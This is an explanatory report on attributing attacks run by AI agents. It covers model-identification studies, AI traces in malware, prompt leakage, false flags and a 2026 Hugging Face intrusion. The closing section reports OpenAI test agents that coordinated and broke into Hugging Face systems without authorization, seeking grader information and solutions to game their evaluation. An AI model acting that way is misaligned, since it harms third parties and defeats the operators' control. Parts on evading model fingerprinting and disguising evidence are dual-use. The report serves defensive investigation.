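Fluent English is no longer good evidence of an educated or native speaker, nor tidy code of an experienced programmer, because a model can produce both for an operator who has neither skill. Comments in the code are no more reliable, because the operator's instructions may control them. In the PromptLock case, the researchers had asked for code without comments.

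Models also undermine one of the linguist's strongest arguments. People rarely word a thing the same way twice, so a long identical string in two texts normally means that somebody copied one from the other, or both from a third. In a 2003 British appeal, a disputed confession and a police interview record both contained the words "I asked her if I could carry her bags". Coulthard searched the web for longer and longer parts of this sentence. The first two words had over 2 million matches, "I asked her if I could carry" had only seven, and the whole sentence had none.

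A model can write the same sentence for unrelated people. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for short jokes while varying one word in its instructions. It wrote the same joke about scientists not trusting atoms with 11 of the 15 words. Two ransom notes that share a long sentence may therefore come from unrelated operators who used the same model.

### Identifying the model

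Each model has something like a personal style, which software can recognize. Bisztray and colleagues wrote 300 templates for programming tasks, filled them in to make 4,000 tasks, and had eight models solve each one in C. They then trained classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest. Their best classifier identified the right model among five candidates 95.4% of the time, when guessing would give 20%. It also distinguished GPT-4.1 from the closely related GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

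Comments were the most useful clue. A simpler classifier told the five models apart with 92.65% accuracy when comments were left in and 85.45% when they were removed. An operator who strips out comments therefore makes the model harder to identify but doesn't hide it. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because each template produced about 13 tasks for every model, so the classifier had usually seen the same model solve a nearly identical task. Bisztray and colleagues did not test deliberate disguise, other programming languages or models missing from the training data.

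For prose, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, collected 11,000 answers from each of five chat models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok 2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. Their classifier identified the right one for 97.1% of the test answers. They then changed the texts in various ways and trained a new classifier on each changed version:

| What the classifier received | Accuracy (guessing gives 20%) |
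|---|---|
| Original answers | 97.1% |
| Answers paraphrased by another model | 91.4% |
| Answers translated into Chinese | 91.8% |
| Words in random order, without punctuation | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, such as headings and lists | 73.1% |
| One-paragraph summaries | 58.1% |

The result for words in random order shows that much of a model's style lies in its word choice, as with the twelve expressions in the Unabomber case. GPT-4o favoured "certainly" and "overall", for example, while Claude used "according to the text" and "based on". The results for translations and summaries show that models also differ in what they mention.

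Paraphrasing can still make detection less reliable. Sun and colleagues trained each new classifier on thousands of texts rewritten in the same way as the test texts, but an investigator rarely knows what rewriting took place. Bisztray and colleagues cite a test called CodeMirage, in which detectors tried to tell AI-written code from human code. Their F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector, dropped from 0.95 to 0.65 when another model had paraphrased the code.

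Related models are also harder to separate. Among four sizes of the same Qwen model, Sun and colleagues identified the right one 59.8% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Training can also transfer style from one model to another. When they trained one copy of a Qwen model on answers from Llama and another on answers from Gemma, a classifier could tell the two copies apart 98.9% of the time, which suggests that each had picked up the style of the answers it was trained on. An operator's privately trained model could therefore resemble a model from a company that had no part in training it.

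The greatest difficulty is a model missing from the classifier's training data. When Sun and colleagues left Grok out, the classifier attributed 82.8% of Grok's answers to ChatGPT. If the classifier labels a ransom note as ChatGPT's, the only other candidate might be an untested model that it mistakes for ChatGPT as often as it did Grok. Even if the classifier recognised every ChatGPT text, the likelihood ratio would then be only 1 / 0.828 = 1.2, which is almost no evidence that ChatGPT wrote the note. The 97.1% applies only when the true source is among the five candidates.

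All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and attackers' agents now mostly run on newer ones. A new classifier would need samples from the current candidate models, preferably of ransom notes and attack scripts instead of chat answers. Its result would be most useful as a lead, helping an investigator decide which models to include in a replay test or which provider to ask for records.

### Signs of AI in malware

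Reports on malware usually rely on visible traces instead of trained classifiers. The security company Arctic Wolf wrote detection rules for traces such as emoji in code, unusually many comments, leftover disclaimers and connections to AI services. It ran the rules on several malware collections, covering February 2025 to February 2026, and they matched 22,331 files.

Some of these traces are much stronger evidence than others. The rule for emoji in batch scripts (simple lists of Windows commands) produced 30% of the matches, but people put emoji in scripts too. Arctic Wolf doesn't report how often its rules match code written without AI, so nobody can tell how many of the 22,331 files are errors. Arctic Wolf also found citation markers that DeepSeek's chatbot inserts when it searches the web. These markers are strong evidence that somebody pasted in a chatbot's answer, because they serve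 no purpose in program code and a person would have no reason to type them.

The clearest traces come from TuxBot, a program that takes over routers, cameras and similar devices and uses them to flood websites with traffic. Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, obtained TuxBot's complete source code and published an analysis in July 2026. About 60 files begin with the same warning that the code is for "educational and authorized security research only". Unit 42 concludes that the model added the warning and the developer failed to remove it.

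On its own, the warning would be fairly weak evidence of AI use. People who publish hacking tools have long put similar notices on them, and a developer could have asked for one to make the project look legitimate. TuxBot's comments are much stronger evidence. Several files contain what looks like a model's reasoning, including interruptions such as "Wait, where is the command?" and references to "the user". One comment is about whether the model should know about files it had created earlier.

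According to the comments in another file, the code protects passwords with a method called Argon2id, but it uses a different method and labels the result as Argon2id. The mismatch suggests that nobody checked the file carefully. An analyst who read only the comments would have missed it and might have credited the developer with some knowledge of cryptography.

That modest conclusion about the operator has limits. Someone can leave text in place without approving it. The archive also held a development version, and Unit 42 found signs that the live control server runs modified code, so the developer may have cleaned up a later version.

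Arctic Wolf could link only about 1.4% of its files, roughly 300, to groups it already knew. It thinks most of the rest came from unknown or less skilled attackers. But it warns that AI makes code by sophisticated groups and petty criminals look the same, so both are harder to attribute. Some of the unlinked files could therefore come from known groups whose usual style has disappeared.

### What can survive of the operator

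The language of an operator's instructions often shows up in the output. Arctic Wolf found comments in Russian, Turkish, Indonesian and Chinese and sorted many of the samples into groups by language. In the Russian group, some comments appeared to preserve the wording of the prompts.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of Russian prompts and 0.5% of English prompts lead to Russian comments. Russian comments would then be 120 times as likely after a Russian prompt as after an English one. This ratio applies to the language of the prompt, not the operator's nationality. Many people outside Russia speak Russian, and anyone, including someone imitating a Russian group, can request Russian comments in one sentence. English comments are weaker evidence because so much of the code that models learn from has them. In the Talos collection, the operator whom analysts believe to be French had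 an instruction file with English headings.

The language groups also come mainly from the 92 scripts that Arctic Wolf examined by hand. It chose some of them for their distinctive attribution markers, so files without such markers are probably underrepresented.

Sometimes part of the request survives in the code. In TuxBot, a comment on a difficult piece of attack code reads: "If the user insists on 'all exploits', I will add it". The inner quotation marks suggest that the developer had asked for all the exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw). The comment is good evidence that the developer wanted that code, but not of who the developer is. It is weaker evidence than a copy of the prompt, because a model can misquote its instructions or anticipate a request that nobody has made.

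Errors, names and boasts in pasted text may be somebody else's. TuxBot contains the phrase "r00ts3c-owned-you", which looks like a signature. Unit 42 traced it to older attack code inside a public project that the developer had copied. An analyst who searched for the phrase would have found the earlier authors. A misspelling in pasted text can mislead in the same way, unless the investigator can show that the suspect makes the same mistake elsewhere and that the usual sources don't contain it.

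Hand edits may be visible where two parts of a program don't fit together. TuxBot stores 58 pieces of scrambled text and unscrambles them with a key when it runs. The key works for 49 of them, but the other nine come out as nonsense because someone scrambled them with an older key that differs by one byte. Unit 42 thinks the developer changed the key in one place and forgot to change it in the other.

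A person editing one line could easily make this mistake, and so could an agent that had only one of the two files in its context. Unit 42 traces most of TuxBot's faults to AI-assisted work. The mismatch shows only that the program changed. A version history or the agent's own records might show who changed it.

Changes across several versions are more informative. Arctic Wolf followed NyxStealer, a commercial program for stealing passwords, through six generations. All six shared a codebase, and the later ones hid the addresses where the program sent stolen data. Arctic Wolf reads the sequence as AI-assisted work that a person deliberately refined. An agent could have written every change, but somebody kept asking for improvements and selling the result. The sequence is therefore better evidence of the operator's aims than of the operator's programming.

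### How much of a prompt leaks into the output

Prompts can also influence a text in ways that are hard to see. Holtzman and West gave models a secret word, such as *violin* or *patience*, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. None of the stories contained the word. The researchers then showed a reader model two stories written with different secret words and asked which one was written with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

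In the two-story test, the reader was right in 64% to 79% of trials for five of the seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, had described a slender stringed instrument and a bow when its secret word was *violin*. For GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, accuracy was slightly but significantly below 50%, so the secret still affected the result, but the reader tended to choose the wrong story. When the reader had to name the secret from a single story, it found the exact word within 20 guesses in 45 of 210 trials.

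When the researchers told the models to avoid any theme associated with the secret, the reader's accuracy fell below 50% for every model except DeepSeek V3.2. One story written to hide *patience* was about a man who smashes a plate and drives off at high speed. For Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy fell from 78% to 25%, so reversing the reader's answers would have made them right 75% of the time.

This is a problem for investigators, who don't know what the prompt said about secrecy. Suppose they have one text and two theories about the prompt, and that these accuracies carry over. With an ordinary secrecy instruction, the reader's choice would favour one theory by a factor of about 3.5 (0.78 / 0.22), but with an instruction to avoid related themes, the same choice would favour the other theory by a factor of 3 (0.75 / 0.25).

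Most attackers probably don't tell an agent to keep a topic out of its writing. When Holtzman and West left out the secrecy instruction, the reader was right 97% to 100% of the time for four of the five models in their main analysis, and 78% for Opus. The kind of text matters more for investigators. Short jokes leaked nothing. Five-paragraph essays were nearly as long as the stories, but they leaked clearly from only one of the five models, Llama 4, at 71%. Holtzman and West suggest that an essay's fixed structure leaves less room for the secret to influence the content. A ransom note also has a fixed structure, with a threat, a price, a deadline and a contact address, so it may leak as little as most of the essays did, though nobody has measured this.

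Recovering a whole prompt is harder than choosing between two words. In 2023 John Morris and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct prompts and recovered 27% of them exactly from Llama 2 7B. Their method needed the probabilities that the model assigned to every possible next token, which a victim never sees. In 2024 Collin Zhang and colleagues showed that ordinary outputs can be enough, but their method combines many outputs from the same prompt. An agent's messages to a victim share a system prompt, but each also depends on a different history of commands and results. A reconstructed prompt would be a useful starting point for a replay test. It would be weak evidence of what the operator typed, because a method that fills gaps with likely wording can invent the detail in dispute.

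### Evidence outside the text

In both malware reports, the best evidence about the operators came from details that had to work or that software recorded automatically. Arctic Wolf lists five Telegram access tokens that were still live when it collected the samples. A model could write a string in the format of a token, but it could hardly invent one that works, and a thief gains nothing by sending stolen data to a stranger's account. A live token therefore probably belongs to the operator, or to the author of code the operator copied unchanged.

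Unit 42 relied on servers that TuxBot shared with other malware, a security certificate that appeared on two of those servers, and the name of the developer's computer. Git, which keeps a history of changes to code, stored that name when the developer copied the public project. The name included an internet domain that pointed to a hosting company in Iran.

Even an automatic record needs checking. In Unit 42's timeline, the developer copied the project in January 2025, but the domain was registered that August. The developer might have used the name on a private network before registering it, an earlier registration might have lapsed, or one of the dates might be wrong. Unit 42 does not explain the gap. The link to Iran is based on where a domain pointed, and people rent servers in countries where they don't live.

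## Comparing incidents and allowing for deception

Some of the best clues to TuxBot's developer came from servers that TuxBot shared with other malware, and nobody could have found them by studying one program alone. Comparing attacks can also help an investigator decide whether the operator or the model chose an artifact. An operator's own mailbox or server is likely to reappear in later attacks, while a name that a model made up on the spot is not. Security companies have long compared attacks, but mostly to work out who was behind them, so their methods need some adapting.

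### How analysts group attacks

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. Technical analysts ask how the intrusion worked, operational analysts ask what kind of operation and attacker it involved, and senior officials ask who was responsible and why. The answers usually become less certain from one level to the next.

Attackers reuse servers and software to save effort, which links their operations. The link is stronger when the shared item is rare. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people wrote Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, and the spying program Duqu, because the two shared important modules that were not widely available. But the security company FireEye found suppliers that gave the same software to several hacking groups.

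*From clusters to actors*, a September 2025 talk by Wilhoit and Falcone, describes the more formal procedure that Unit 42 now uses. Analysts start with an activity cluster, normally at least two events that share a file, server, method or type of victim, and write down why they think the link is more than a coincidence. They turn the cluster into a temporary threat group once they are confident that a single actor is behind it, usually after at least six months of observation. To name the actor, they need several pieces of evidence on each of the four points of a standard scheme called the Diamond Model: the adversary, its infrastructure, its capabilities and its victims.

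Agents weaken some of these links. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, told agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to imitate five state-backed groups from Russia, China and North Korea. They took the instructions from the groups' public profiles in MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods, and ran 20 attacks on simulated networks that other agents defended. Whichever group they imitated, all the agents began by scanning for targets, listing network services and guessing passwords. Differences between the groups appeared only later, and only on the less protected of the two networks, where the agents got further.

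On that network, 55–80% of the techniques the agents used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating. This figure may overstate how well they imitated the groups, because the profiles are long and the groups share many methods. It would be more informative alongside the score of an agent with no group to imitate. Some of the real groups write custom malware or try to destroy forensic evidence, but no agent did either. All the attacks used the same model and harness, so other agents may not start in the same way.

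A change of model can mislead analysts in the opposite direction, by making one operator look like two. When an operator switches to a new model, many small habits may change at once, since even successive models from one company differ in their defaults. Unit 42 treats a sudden change of methods as a possible sign of a different actor.

### Looking for evidence against each explanation

Analysts who already suspect a group tend to collect evidence that points to it. Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* (1999), a chapter by a former CIA officer, sets out a procedure to counter this habit. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation and draws up a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side. The analyst then takes one piece of evidence at a time and marks whether it fits each explanation. Evidence that fits them all equally well (a likelihood ratio of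 1) can't help to choose between them, just as a high temperature shows that a patient is ill but not what the illness is. Finally, the analyst tries to disprove the explanations and provisionally prefers the one with the least evidence against it, not the one with the most evidence for it.

In this invented example, malware in two attacks sends stolen files to the same server address:

| Evidence | One operator supplied the address | The model made it up each time | A second attacker copied it from a report |
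|---|---|---|---|
| Both scripts have fluent English comments | + | + | + |
| The address is the same in both attacks | + | − | + |
| The server accepted the files both times | + | − − | − |
| No report had mentioned the address before the second attack | + | + | − − |

The comments fit every explanation, so the analyst can delete that row. Nothing in the table counts against a single operator, or against two unrelated attackers who rented space on the same server from a criminal service. An analyst who had not thought of the second explanation would have been too sure of the first.

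Heuer acknowledges that counting minus signs gives only a rough ranking, because one strong contradiction can outweigh several weak ones. Dhami and colleagues (2019) note that critics have found several shortcomings in the method. Analysts can replace the signs with probabilities, but these may be no more reliable than the guesses they are based on. Rid and Buchanan warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight" and suggest that even the Diamond Model may imply too much precision.

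An investigator deciding who chose an artifact can fill in much of the table by asking whether the value recurs, whether it has to work, and whether anyone spent money or effort on it.

### Does the value recur?

People often give themselves away by reusing a name. Rid and Buchanan describe how the operator of Silk Road, an online drug market, advertised it under a username he had used in an old request for technical help, which included an email address with his real name.

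When an agent did the work, a value that recurs across attacks is informative only if the model would be unlikely to produce it again by itself, so the investigator needs a replay test. Suppose a folder called *kestrel-07* appears in two attacks but in none of 1,000 reruns. The model then probably produces that name less than 0.3% of the time. Suppose also that an operator who had put the name in the instructions would keep it for the next attack half the time. The name is then at least 0.5 / 0.003 = 167 times as likely to recur if the operator supplied it as if the model made it up afresh. For the password that Claude Opus 4.6 produced in 36% of Irregular's runs, the ratio would be only 0.5 / 0.36 = 1.4.

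These ratios assume that the investigator had a reason to compare those two attacks. A company that searches 1,000 attacks for any match compares 499,500 pairs. If one in 100,000 pairs of unrelated attacks shares such a name, about five pairs will match by chance.

Even a match too unlikely to be chance shows only that the two values are connected in some way, not that the same operator chose both. The connection may be the agent software, which can put the same folder name or User-Agent into the attacks of unrelated operators. An investigator can check this by running a clean copy of the software without the operator's instructions.

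It also helps to know whether the two attacks used the same software. Pasquini and colleagues built decoy services that reveal which software an agent uses. Some harnesses, for example, hide passwords from the model, so an agent that tries to log in with the masked version reveals that its harness does this. The method identified the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs, and the correct model out of 15 about 90% of the time. If the same value appears in attacks from two different harnesses, shared software is a less likely explanation. But the accuracy figures apply only to known harnesses and models, and the defender has to set up the decoys before the attack.

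An agent's saved notes can also carry a default from one attack to the next. An agent might make up an account name during an attack in March, save it in a notes file and use it again in an attack in April. The repeated name links the two attacks to the same operation, but the operator may never have read it. Saved notes become a more plausible explanation if other trivial details from the March attack also reappear, such as an invented ticket number.

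Finally, anyone can copy a value from a security report, so the investigator should check whether the second attack happened before the value became public. Even if it did, attackers may have shared the value privately.

### Does it have to work?

An extortionist who wants to negotiate needs an inbox that somebody reads, and a thief needs a server to store the stolen files. A model is very unlikely to guess a working address that the operator controls, so such an address in a trace probably came from the operator. The same inference doesn't work for an account or folder name on the victim's machine, because almost any name would do.

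The operator must be able to use the item, since a model can also recall a working address that belongs to a stranger. A reply from the inbox that shows knowledge of the attack would be much better evidence than a working address alone. Seeing the same item in more than one attack can add to the evidence, as with JADEPUFFER's Proton Mail address, which appeared again in a second attack.

Unit 42's scoring system reflects the same idea. Its analysts rate the reliability of each source from A to F and the credibility of each piece of information from 1 to 6. An internet address starts at 4, "doubtfully true", because one address can host many unrelated services and can soon pass to a different user. Analysts may raise the score if the address is written into malware and they see the malware communicating with it during an attack.

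But an agent can find a working server during the attack. In 8 of the 10 runs on the less protected network, Balassone and colleagues' agents took over Velociraptor, the program the defenders used to manage their computers, and sent commands through it. The instructions had not mentioned this method. An investigator who saw only that the attack depended on a working server could have wrongly concluded that the operator had supplied the server.

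An item that doesn't work is not necessarily a default either. The operator may have mistyped it, the provider may have closed the account, or the attacker may have wanted only to destroy data or, as with PromptLock, to demonstrate a technique.

### Did anyone have to pay for it or maintain it?

Registering a domain or renting a server takes some effort and leaves records. Rid and Buchanan distinguish servers that attackers hijack, rent and own. A rented server may lead investigators to registration details and logs at the provider, and one that the attackers own may lead them to a physical location. A researcher at the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the online name "cpyy" to a real person. That person's photographs then led to a Chinese military building in Shanghai.

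Registration dates are especially useful. If somebody registered an unusual domain in March and an agent's malware used it in June, the model almost certainly did not make it up in June. The model could still have read the domain somewhere, so the investigator also needs to know whether the owner was connected to the attack. Months of renewals and repairs suggest somebody wanted to keep the server running.

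Cost is weaker evidence when the attacker didn't bear it. The attacker pays nothing for a free mailbox, and the owner of a hijacked server pays its bills. An agent with access to a payment account could also register a domain under a name the model made up. The operator would then have paid for a default, perhaps without reading the name.

A rented server that receives stolen files passes both the function test and the cost test. Passing the cost test adds little to passing the function test, because someone nearly always pays for a working server.

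### Olympic Destroyer

Someone who knows what investigators look for can plant it. The best-documented example comes from February 2018, when malware disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It reportedly took the Games' website offline, so people could not print their tickets, and reporters at the opening ceremony lost their Wi-Fi. Within days, people had blamed several different groups for the program, which Talos had named Olympic Destroyer. Talos reviewed the clues:

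| Suspect | Clue | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Lazarus, a North Korean group | A file name similar to one from a bank theft, and a routine that wiped only the first 4,096 bytes of large files | Anyone could read about both in public reports |
| APT3, a Chinese group | 18.5% of the code matched the group's password-stealing tool | The group's tool was based on Mimikatz, which anyone can download |
| APT10, another Chinese group | A function for creating encryption keys that reportedly only this group had used | A similar function may have existed in code that nobody had examined |
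| The authors of NotPetya, destructive malware from 2017 | Similar ways of stealing passwords and spreading | The methods relied on widely available tools |

The program also contained code from a public demonstration of EternalBlue, an exploit that NotPetya had used, but never ran it. Talos suspected that the code was put there to mislead analysts, though it could also have been left over from an unfinished feature.

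The strongest clue pointing to Lazarus was the Rich header in Olympic Destroyer's file-wiping component. Microsoft's programming tools add this record to the programs they build, and it lists the tools used and how many components each one contributed. The header was identical to one in malware from Bluenoroff, a part of Lazarus, which suggested that the same people had built both.

Analysts at the security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the file, according to its research site, Securelist. The header indicated that the developer had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft toolset from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when that version came out, and its startup code came from Visual Studio 2010. When the analysts built almost identical code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header, so somebody had copied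 the header from the Bluenoroff file.

The analysts also found a version of the program with what appeared to be its genuine header. Somebody had uploaded it from France to a malware-scanning service on 9 February. According to its timestamp, the attackers built it less than two hours after the attack on Pyeongchang's hotels. It lacked the original's 60-minute delay before shutdown, and Kaspersky thinks the attackers were in a hurry and forgot to add the fake header. Attackers can change a file's timestamp, but the scanning service recorded the upload about three hours after the time this one gave.

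SBS reported that Kaspersky's Vitaly Kamluk was certain the attackers had inserted the false fingerprint to resemble Lazarus, but did not know who they were. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* noted that the attackers had used a privacy service and a hosting provider previously associated with Sofacy, a Russian-speaking group, but still left the question of their identity open. CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a case page from NATO's cyber-defence centre, cites the British government's October 2020 announcement blaming Russia.

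The exact match did little to separate Lazarus from a skilled imitator, because somebody trying to frame Lazarus would want that match. It was still persuasive because few people would have thought to fake a Rich header. The forger's mistake was to copy the header without changing the parts of the program that should have agreed with it. Investigators of agent attacks can look for similar contradictions, such as a file that an agent supposedly created before its model existed.

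### Copying a group from a published report

AI makes imitation easier. In 2025, for *Do Security Blogs Enable Vibe-Coded Cybercrime?*, Flores, Huq and colleagues at the security company Trend Micro gave Claude 4 Opus, working through a coding agent, the company's published analysis of Earth Alux, an espionage group. The model wrote code, first in Python and then in C, that imitated the first stage of the group's backdoor, its way of surviving a restart, and a component that loads other malware.

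The copy resembled the original only as far as the report had described it, and it needed work by someone with technical skill before it would run properly. Flores and colleagues don't give a similarity score, and they didn't ask analysts to tell the two apart, so we don't know how many would have been fooled. In a real attack, investigators could also compare the servers, the victims and the attackers' aims, which copying code doesn't reproduce. heise's *Vibe malware*, a news report on the experiment, concluded that the technique would appeal more to groups that want to mislead investigators than to beginners.

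Security companies could make copies easier to spot by leaving a few details out of their reports. If a later attack matches the unpublished details, the attacker can't have taken them from the report. This would not stop someone who has the malware itself, as the forger of the Rich header evidently did. But Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing more detail improves attribution, because other researchers can check the evidence and add to it. Flores and colleagues also want companies to keep publishing, but to first test how a model could misuse what they describe.

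A model may also imitate a group without anyone planning it. Published reports can end up in training data, so an agent might use a known group's file name by default. An investigator should check whether the model produces the name in a replay test before treating it as a link to the group or a false flag.

### Disguising a choice as a default

An operator can also plant evidence that seems to point to nobody. They might choose a password that a particular model often produces, use an example from public documentation, or ask a model for a name and paste it into the agent's instructions. An investigator who had learned to recognise model defaults would conclude that nobody chose the item. That mistake could hide a link between two attacks or support a later claim that the agent acted without orders.

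Operators can disguise a password they chose as a model's default, which limits how strongly a default password can count as evidence that the model chose it. Nobody has measured how often operators do this. If one in 50 operators who specify a password did, and half of those chose the password that Claude Opus 4.6 produced in 36% of Irregular's runs, the probability of seeing that password when an operator specified one would be at least 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The likelihood ratio would then be at most 0.36 / 0.01 = 36 in favour of a default. If one in ten operators used this disguise, the maximum would fall to 7.2.

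Heuer warns against ruling out deception just because there is no evidence of it, since a good deception leaves little. But an investigator who can explain away every clue as a trick will never reach a conclusion. Heuer suggests considering what motive, opportunity and means the deceiver would have, and what they would stand to lose. Disguising a folder name takes almost no effort. Replacing a working wallet with a documentation address could lose the operator the ransom, so a disguise is much less likely there unless the operator doesn't need the money.

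If the prose and harness suggest one model but the password is typical of another, somebody may have planted the password, or the agent may have delegated part of the work to a different model. Pasquini and colleagues told six models to give a false name when a decoy service asked what they were. The models' stated names became less reliable, but their writing still helped to identify them. Agents also give a retired model's name by default, so a false name does not prove deception.

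### Stating likelihood and confidence

Investigators need to express the remaining doubt in words that readers will understand in the same way. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as ICD 203, is the directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that sets these terms for US intelligence agencies. Unit 42 follows the agencies' standard too. The directive gives two sets of terms and strongly encourages analysts not to mix them:

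| First set | Second set | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

These terms describe how probable a conclusion is after the analyst has considered everything, so they don't suit a likelihood ratio. The directive also doesn't apply to purely law-enforcement information. An expert witness in England would follow the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance instead.

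Confidence is separate from likelihood and depends on the quality and quantity of the sources, the reasoning and the analyst's understanding of the subject. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. For example, "We have high confidence that the operator probably supplied the address" breaks this rule.

The distinction is hard to apply. In a paper written in 2019 and released by the government five years later, the National Intelligence University (2024) objects that the original 2007 directive never defined confidence levels and that agencies used different criteria. Analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. The paper also shows that likelihood and confidence can't be fully independent. An analyst can sensibly write that one country will probably invade another and then, in a new sentence, that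 confidence in this judgment is moderate. But it makes no sense to write that the invasion is almost certain and that confidence is low, because such weak support can't justify near-certainty.

The same problem arises with *svc_nightly*, the invented account name from the earlier example. The probability that the model supplied it is nearly 99% ("almost certain") if one operator in 1,000 would choose that name, but 79% ("likely") if one in 50 would. Since the investigator can only guess which figure is closer, a defensible finding could read: "The model likely supplied the account name. Confidence in this judgment is low because it depends on an untested estimate of how often operators choose that name."

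## Judging actions that nobody may have ordered

Knowing who chose an account name doesn't settle whether anyone ordered the break-in. An agent with a lawful task may attack a stranger's server because that looks like a way to finish the task. The victim may be unable to tell whether a person planned the attack, because the commands can be the same either way.

Several such cases came to light in 2026. In some, investigators could compare the agents' actions with their operators' instructions.

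### Signs that an agent improvised

The assigned task is the best evidence of whether the operator ordered an attack. Instructions that name the victim show that the operator ordered it. If the instructions describe a different task and never mention the victim, the agent probably improvised. An instruction such as "get this file, whatever it takes" falls in between, because it invites extreme methods without naming one.

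If the instructions are missing, an agent's choice of target may still reveal its task. A thief looks for money or secrets to sell, while an improvising agent looks for whatever its task requires. If an agent breaks into a statistics office and looks only for one table of hospital admissions, its whole assignment may have been to find that table.

The order of events can also help show whether anyone ordered an attack. Agents tend to improvise attacks after ordinary methods fail, so the logs may show the agent requesting a page normally, trying a second public source, and attacking only when both have failed. If someone had ordered the attack, the agent would have had little reason to try the second source. But human attackers also look around a public website before they break in, so a few ordinary visits are weak evidence that the agent improvised.

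Investigators can also ask who gained. A ransom demand or a sale of stolen data suggests that a person ordered the attack, or at least exploited it. The absence of profit is weaker evidence that nobody ordered it, since people also order attacks to spy or to cause damage.

Suppose failed attempts to get public data precede 80% of improvised attacks and 5% of ordered ones. Finding such attempts would multiply the odds of improvisation by 16. If ordered attacks were 100 times as common as improvised ones, the odds of improvisation would still be only 16 to 100, a probability of about 14%. These figures are invented, because nobody has measured the real ones. Signs of improvisation also overlap, because an agent that needs one table will both fail to get it and attack the site that holds it, so the ratios for those two signs can't simply be multiplied.

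### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an intruder had broken into part of the company's systems. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and concluded that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack. The agent system appeared to use a harness made for security research. Hugging Face did not know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated or a downloadable model without restrictions.

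The company was right about the agents, but both suggestions fit an attacker who had picked a model for the purpose. Neither describes the true explanation, which was a developer testing its own models. Hugging Face also wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", which implies an attempt to mislead. Some of this activity may instead have been duplicated or abandoned work by agents that interfered with one another, but the disclosure gives no examples that would let us check.

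On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during a test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased research model. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity in its research systems. They found Hugging Face credentials there and asked Hugging Face to replace them. On 20 July they concluded that the two incidents were probably connected. OpenAI therefore identified its models from the records it held as their operator, not from the style or content of what Hugging Face had received.

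OpenAI was both the operator and the maker of the models, which is unusual. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve secret data, called a flag. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking.

The fullest outside account of the instructions is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (26 August 2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

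METR found that the instructions told each agent to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. So OpenAI ordered an attack on a test program, but METR reports no instruction to attack Hugging Face. One agent wrote in its reasoning, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found no agent that concluded that attacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

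The attack began with agents failing at their tasks. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its programs are impossible to exploit through the intended flaw. About 1,200 agents, mostly with impossible tasks, found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had already worked out their flags by other means. They expected the test's grader to reject a flag obtained that way, so they looked for information about the grader.

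METR had an AI model sort the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, but did not have time to check the classifications closely. The grader was mentioned by 97 agents and was the main motive for about 60%. Solutions or records of earlier attempts were mentioned by 89 and were the main motive for about 30%. OpenAI had described the goal in its first announcement as obtaining test solutions, so even the operator's understanding of the motive changed once people read more of the transcripts.

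The attack benefited nobody. Even the agents didn't need it to pass, because OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag. They could have submitted the flags they already had.

Some agents received their orders from other agents. An assignment or division of labour was one of the motives for 25 of the 100. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first went ahead. An investigator who recovered only this exchange could easily have mistaken the second agent for a human commander. OpenClaw's sub-agent transcripts make the same mistake easy because they label the main agent's words as the user's.

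A replay test would also have to include these messages from other agents. Of 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined the attack. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never found the board. Rerunning one agent with only its original instructions would probably rarely lead to an attack on Hugging Face, so the investigator might wrongly conclude that somebody must have ordered the original one.

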